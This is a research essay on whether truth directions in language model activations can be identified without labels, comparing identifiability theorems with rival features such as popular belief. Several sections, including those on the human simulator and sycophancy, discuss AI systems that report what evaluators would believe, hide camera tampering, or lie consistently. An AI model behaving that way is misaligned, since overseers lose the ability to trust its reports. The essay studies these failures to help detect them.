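A condition can single out truth only if truth meets it and no rival feature does. Most of the recovery theorems concern images, sounds or simulated factors, so the table's verdicts about truth are inferences from the theorems' premises, not experimental results.

| Condition | Does truth meet it? | Label-free test | Rivals that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
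| Independence and non-Gaussianity | Non-Gaussian, but rarely independent | Only if the mixing is linear | Popular belief, negation, truth of the underlying claim |
| Auxiliary variable | Not if truth has two values | Partial | Anything that changes in step with truth |
| The model's own behaviour | Only if truth affects its answers | None known | Whatever else drives the answers |
| Several views | Yes, but so does the rest of the meaning | Shows agreement, not content | Popular belief, human judgement |
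| Pairs | Not in contrast pairs | Partial | Anything that flips when truth does |

### Independence and non-Gaussianity

For linear ICA to find truth, the activations would have to be a linear mixture of independent factors, with truth among them and at most one of them Gaussian. A two-valued truth factor is never Gaussian, but it is rarely independent of the other factors, because people tend to believe true statements and to write plausible ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that probes trained with labels probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, since language models learn largely by imitating human text.

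Suppose truth and popularity are both balanced ±1 factors that agree on 90% of statements, and the activations are a noiseless linear mixture of the two. The table shows the excess kurtosis of four projections, each rescaled to variance 1.

| Projection | Share of statements where it is zero | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | −2 |
| Popularity | 0% | −2 |
| Truth plus popularity | 10% | −1.89 |
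| Truth minus popularity | 90% | 7 |

A search for the largest absolute excess kurtosis returns the difference between truth and popularity, which is nonzero only for popular myths and surprising facts. A search for the lowest excess kurtosis finds truth and popularity exactly, despite their correlation, because both are balanced two-valued variables and only such variables reach the minimum of −2. This search would need a nearly noiseless data set with equal numbers of true and false statements. Even then, it would not show which of the two factors is truth.

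Negation adds further candidates. In balanced data, negation and the truth of the underlying claim also reach −2 if the model represents each along its own direction.

An analyst can test the linear version of the premise without labels by checking whether the recovered components still depend on each other. If they do, the model is wrong. No such test exists for nonlinear mixing, because Darmois's construction always yields independent components.

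A researcher can also make truth and popularity independent by design, with 250 statements in each of the four combinations. This requires labels for both properties and removes only the rival property that the researcher had in mind. It can also introduce a new one. False but popular statements are easiest to find in lists of misconceptions, and true but unpopular ones in quiz books. If the researcher used those sources, their style would reveal the truth value of half the data set, even though truth and popularity were balanced.

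*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models distinguish belief from truth. A probe that separates what people of a past era believed from what they would have rejected is nearly perpendicular to the paper's truth probe. But perpendicular probes can still give similar scores on ordinary text, where belief and truth mostly coincide. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

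### Topic, speaker or prompt as an auxiliary variable

Methods that use an auxiliary variable require the latent factors to be independent only within each topic, speaker or prompt, but truth probably isn't independent of the other factors even then. Within medicine, true claims are more popular than false ones, and most speakers sound more confident when they are right.

The rank condition raises a separate problem, even if each speaker's confidence is unrelated to the truth of particular statements. For a ±1 factor, the parameter λ in Khemakhem and colleagues' model is half the log odds of +1. The table gives λ for four imaginary speakers.

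| Speaker | True statements | Confident statements | λ for (truth, confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | (0, 0) |
| B | 80% | 80% | (0.69, 0.69) |
| C | 90% | 90% | (1.10, 1.10) |
| D | 80% | 50% | (0.69, 0) |

Speakers A, B and C fail the rank condition because truth and confidence always change together across them. Subtracting A's log density from B's leaves 0.69 × (truth + confidence), plus a constant. A classifier trained to tell A from B would give a hesitant truth and a confident falsehood the same score, and data from C would only add a larger multiple of the same sum. Speaker D, who is reliable but hesitant, separates the two factors, because the difference between D and A depends only on truth.

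An analyst could detect part of this failure without labels. If the log density ratios for B and C are proportional apart from a constant, the speakers reveal only one direction of change. But the analyst wouldn't know whether that direction was truth, confidence or a blend. D's usefulness also depends on D differing from A in no third respect, such as vocabulary.

The continuity requirement is a harder obstacle, because the theorem doesn't cover a factor that takes only the values +1 and −1. Theorems for discrete factors exist, but Liu and colleagues observe that they typically assume a specific graph of dependencies and an invertible mapping from factors to data.

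We could instead treat truth as graded, for example as the probability that the model assigns to a statement. That would satisfy continuity, but it would define truth in terms of the model's confidence, which isn't a single quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, whereas calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. A method that recovered a graded factor could have found either kind of confidence.

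Topics and prompts can violate the theorem's assumptions when used as the auxiliary variable. The theorem's exponential families allow each factor the same range of values for every value of the auxiliary variable, but a factor that represents the topic is constant once the topic is known. The mixing function must also stay the same for every value of the auxiliary variable, but a prompt can change how a model processes the statement that follows. Farquhar and colleagues found signs of this in Chinchilla on questions about common misconceptions. Telling the model to read each question literally made label-free probes more accurate, although the instruction did not change which answers were true.

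*Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* applies a method of this family to text. It uses CEBRA, a contrastive method based on nonlinear ICA, with emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. The learned space was linearly separable, which is unsurprising because the method used the labels in training. Different random initialisations gave the same space up to a linear map. This consistency supports the theory, but someone without labels could not identify a truth direction in a space known only up to a linear map. The experiment tested only emotions.

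### The model's own behaviour

A model's answers are an auxiliary variable that needs no labelling. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort inputs into behaviour classes, for instance by clustering the probabilities the model gives to an answer. They then look for the concepts that must change to move an input from one class to another.

The running example is a model that judges whether a person earns six figures. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants and lecturers its answer depends on gender. This gives four classes. Only gender separates the two middle classes, and only occupation separates each outer class from its neighbour.

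The theorem assumes that the log probability of each class is linear in the concepts, apart from a normalising term, and that every concept is the only difference between some pair of classes. Under these assumptions, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. The method applies the second assumption by choosing a candidate change in one coordinate for each pair of classes and requiring some example in one class to match an example in the other after the change.

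Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers, so both premises could hold by design. With Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered concepts had a mean correlation of 0.81 with gender and occupation level. An autoencoder that also predicted the behaviour class reached 0.54, and sparse autoencoders had a reported score of 0.51. Goyal and colleagues caution that the comparison with sparse autoencoders is limited because those aren't trained to predict behaviour.

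They also studied when the same model refuses requests, using three classes of refusal probability. The method found two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. The true concepts are unknown here, and they acknowledge that the sparsity premise can't be verified.

The premises could hold for truth in a mildly sycophantic model. Suppose the model nearly always answers "yes" to true claims, sometimes answers "yes" to false claims that the user endorses, and rarely answers "yes" to other false claims. The last two classes differ only in the user's opinion, and moving from the first class to the second requires changing only truth. The method could then separate truth from the user's opinion without any truth labels, which contrast-consistent search can't guarantee.

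However, the method recovers only what drives the answers. If a model repeats popular beliefs, the method recovers popularity. If the model represents the truth but doesn't use it to answer, truth doesn't separate any two classes, so the method can't find it. A model that consistently lies does use the truth, so the method might recover the factor, but with "true" linked to the answer "no". The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which end of the factor means "true".

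### Paraphrases, translations and several models

Paraphrases and translations preserve a claim's truth, but they also preserve the rest of its meaning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem would therefore at best recover truth in a block with other features of the claim, such as how surprising it is and how many people believe it. An analyst can check without labels whether a feature has the same value for a sentence and its paraphrase or translation. This check can rule out features of the wording, such as an added word or a difference in tense, but not other features of the claim.

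Requiring a feature to keep its value under translation might rule out a few more alternatives to truth. Some beliefs are common in one language community and rare in another, so a feature for local popularity could differ between a French sentence and its Japanese translation, even though both have the same truth value. If the model also represented worldwide popularity or the beliefs of one particular group, this requirement would not rule those features out.

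Using several models provides another kind of view. The theorem for noisy recordings and the method that estimates accuracies from three readings both require the models' errors to be independent. But models trained on overlapping text are likely to share misconceptions, so their agreement would be as much evidence of a common source as of truth.

### The human simulator

The rival to truth that is hardest to rule out is what a person would conclude from the available evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system controls the vault, and a prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this footage accurately, the model must somehow represent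 the tampering.

The researchers want to ask the prediction model whether the diamond is really in the room. They attach a second output, called a reporter, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The direct translator reads the prediction model's own picture of events and translates it into human terms.
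- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same loss. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in the training data prevents training from finding the human simulator, though they don't claim that it would.

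More cameras would provide more views, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is a lasting solution, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. Using multiple views of a statement has the same limit. What a person would believe about a claim rarely depends on its wording or language, and a careful person's beliefs would also be logically consistent. Paraphrases and rules about negation therefore can't distinguish what such a person would believe from what is true.

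Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the AI system considers it most probable, and a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. In one example, engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct. All their labels are right because the training set contains no bugs that an engineer would miss. Answering honestly and simulating the evaluator are then both optimal in training, but they give different answers about code with well-hidden bugs.

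One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the system can learn the pattern of the mistakes, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. A second theorem covers evaluators who are always right in training but would err in some other situation. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof uses the fact that behaviour in training cannot distinguish two goals that have the same optimal behaviour in every training situation.

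This resembles the 2019 theorem on disentanglement, since both results show that a wrong solution fits as well as the right one, and both allow for an inductive bias that favours the right one. Friedl and colleagues limit their result to feedback that depends on behaviour, and leave feedback from a system's internals to future work. Access to activations could therefore help, but only if researchers could tell the feature for the system's own beliefs from the feature for human beliefs, which is the same identifiability problem.

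Some proposals try to recognise the human simulator by what it computes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one in which an auxiliary model tries to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. If the auxiliary model succeeds, the reporter may be simulating people. But people are often right, so an honest reporter's activations would also help to predict what people say.

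A better test would use questions that people could not answer when the model was trained but can answer later. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. A simulator of earlier human judgement should get some of these questions wrong. But a probe that passed could be tracking either the truth or what better-informed people would say.

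### Contrast pairs and other edits

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues on pairs requires the set of unchanged factors to vary, so that each factor is sometimes the only one that two pairs both leave unchanged. In contrast pairs, this set is always the same. Changing "Yes" to "No" always flips the answer word, the truth of the text, its agreement with popular opinion and its agreement with any speaker named in the prompt, but never changes the question or its topic. We could therefore hope to recover at most one block for the features that flip.

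Contrast pairs also violate the theorem's assumption that any factor that changes takes a fresh random value, because truth in a pair always takes the opposite value. Normalisation removes the average effect of the answer word but leaves the other features in the block.

More varied edits can meet the condition on shared sets without any edit that isolates truth. Take "Paris is in France", and count truth, city and country as the factors:

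- "Paris is in Italy" changes the country and the truth value.
- "Rome is in France" changes the city and the truth value.
- "Rome is in Italy" changes the city and the country.

Each edit leaves a different factor unchanged, which satisfies the condition. The theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires independent factors and here the city and country determine the truth value. Popular belief also changes whenever truth does in these examples, so the edits wouldn't distinguish the two.

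The truth of a statement always depends on what it means and on the state of the world, so an edit that leaves both unchanged can't change its truth. Researchers can get around this by making up a small world. After the sentence "The key is in the red box", the statement "The red box is empty" is false, and a different first sentence would make it true. This method still relies on labels, but they are easy to produce because the researchers decide what is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also work when the context determines what is true. That suggests some connection between factual truth and truth set by context, but people find both easy to judge, so a human simulator would also get both right.

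### Sparse changes between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that may differ in several unknown concepts. The method subtracts one text's activation vector from the other's and trains a linear autoencoder on the differences. Among the solutions that reconstruct the differences perfectly, it selects the one with the fewest nonzero concept changes.

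Their theorem recovers each concept's changes, up to order and scale, under four premises:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent.
3. The changes in the data span all the concepts that ever change.
4. For every such concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must have a continuous distribution.

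The concepts may be correlated, and the analyst doesn't need to know which ones changed. Contrast pairs fail the fourth premise because no pair leaves truth unchanged. Random pairs of statements, which Joshi and colleagues suggest using in practice, would provide enough variety. But a ±1 truth factor can change only by −2 or +2, and Joshi and colleagues list a finite set of possible changes as a case that violates the premise.

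For truth and popularity, this violation can change the answer. If they again agree on 90% of statements and we draw pairs at random, both factors change in 41% of pairs, and each changes alone in 9%. Describing the changes by truth and popularity therefore takes an average of 1.00 nonzero numbers per pair. The difference between truth and popularity changes in only 18.5% of pairs, so describing the changes by truth and this difference takes an average of 0.685 nonzero numbers per pair.

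The sparsest solution therefore contains the difference and either truth or popularity, and sparsity does not favor one over the other. Even if the method returned truth, steering along that coordinate would also change popularity, because the difference would stay fixed. In this example, the correct pair, truth and popularity, is the sparsest only if the two agree on between one third and two thirds of statements.

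The experiments use the mean correlation coefficient to compare each recovered concept with known labels. The table gives results for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a set of released sparse autoencoders. The linear probe was trained on labels.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
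| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The clearest gain came from simple word pairs built to have correlated concepts. On TruthfulQA, the gain over GemmaScope was about 0.02, roughly the standard deviation that Joshi and colleagues report for their own method. The TruthfulQA pairs came from an existing benchmark with explicit contrasts, so people had already judged which answers were truthful. The result is compatible with partial recovery of truth, but it doesn't show whether the method could find truth without such judgements.

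### Choosing and naming a component

Suppose a method recovered 1,024 separate components, as its theorem guarantees, and one of them was truth. Someone would still have to identify that component and decide which end meant "true". Each component has two possible signs, so there are 2,048 candidates. A true-or-false label has two possible outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee that each label will remove more than half of the remaining candidates. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, guaranteeing the right choice requires at least 11 labels.

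Eleven labels are enough only if every labelled statement splits the remaining candidates evenly. If the statements are chosen at random and wrong components behave like independent coin flips, about one wrong candidate survives 11 labels on average, and 0.002 survive 20. A truth component that is right only 90% of the time needs more labels, but not many. It would almost always get at least 40 of 50 labelled statements right, and the expected number of coin-flip candidates that do as well is about 0.02.

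This is much less work than labelling a whole data set, and it would be a benefit of identifiability. If the components were known only up to a linear map, infinitely many directions would remain, and this count would not apply.

Joshi and colleagues describe two ways to name a component. In an experiment on biographies, they chose the component that correlated best with gender labels. They also suggest adding each component's vector to the activations in turn and reading what the model writes. A reader can recognize a gender component this way by counting pronouns, but to recognize a truth component, the reader has to judge whether the text has become more accurate, which is another way of supplying labels.

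Rivals that closely resemble truth take more labels to rule out. A rival that agrees with truth on 95% of statements has a 57% chance of matching every label after 11 random statements, 36% after 20 and 5% after 60. Choosing statements on which the candidates disagree is much more efficient. If the rival is popular belief, an expert can label statements from a list of misconceptions.

Easy questions are a poor source of labels for singling out truth, because truth and the other candidates tend to agree on them. This may be one reason Canavan and colleagues found that adding labels from an easy task didn't reliably keep label-free methods tracking truth. If two candidates agree on every labelled statement, more labels of the same kind can't separate them. A perfect simulator of the people who supply the labels is such a candidate, and it differs from truth only on statements that those people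 would get wrong.
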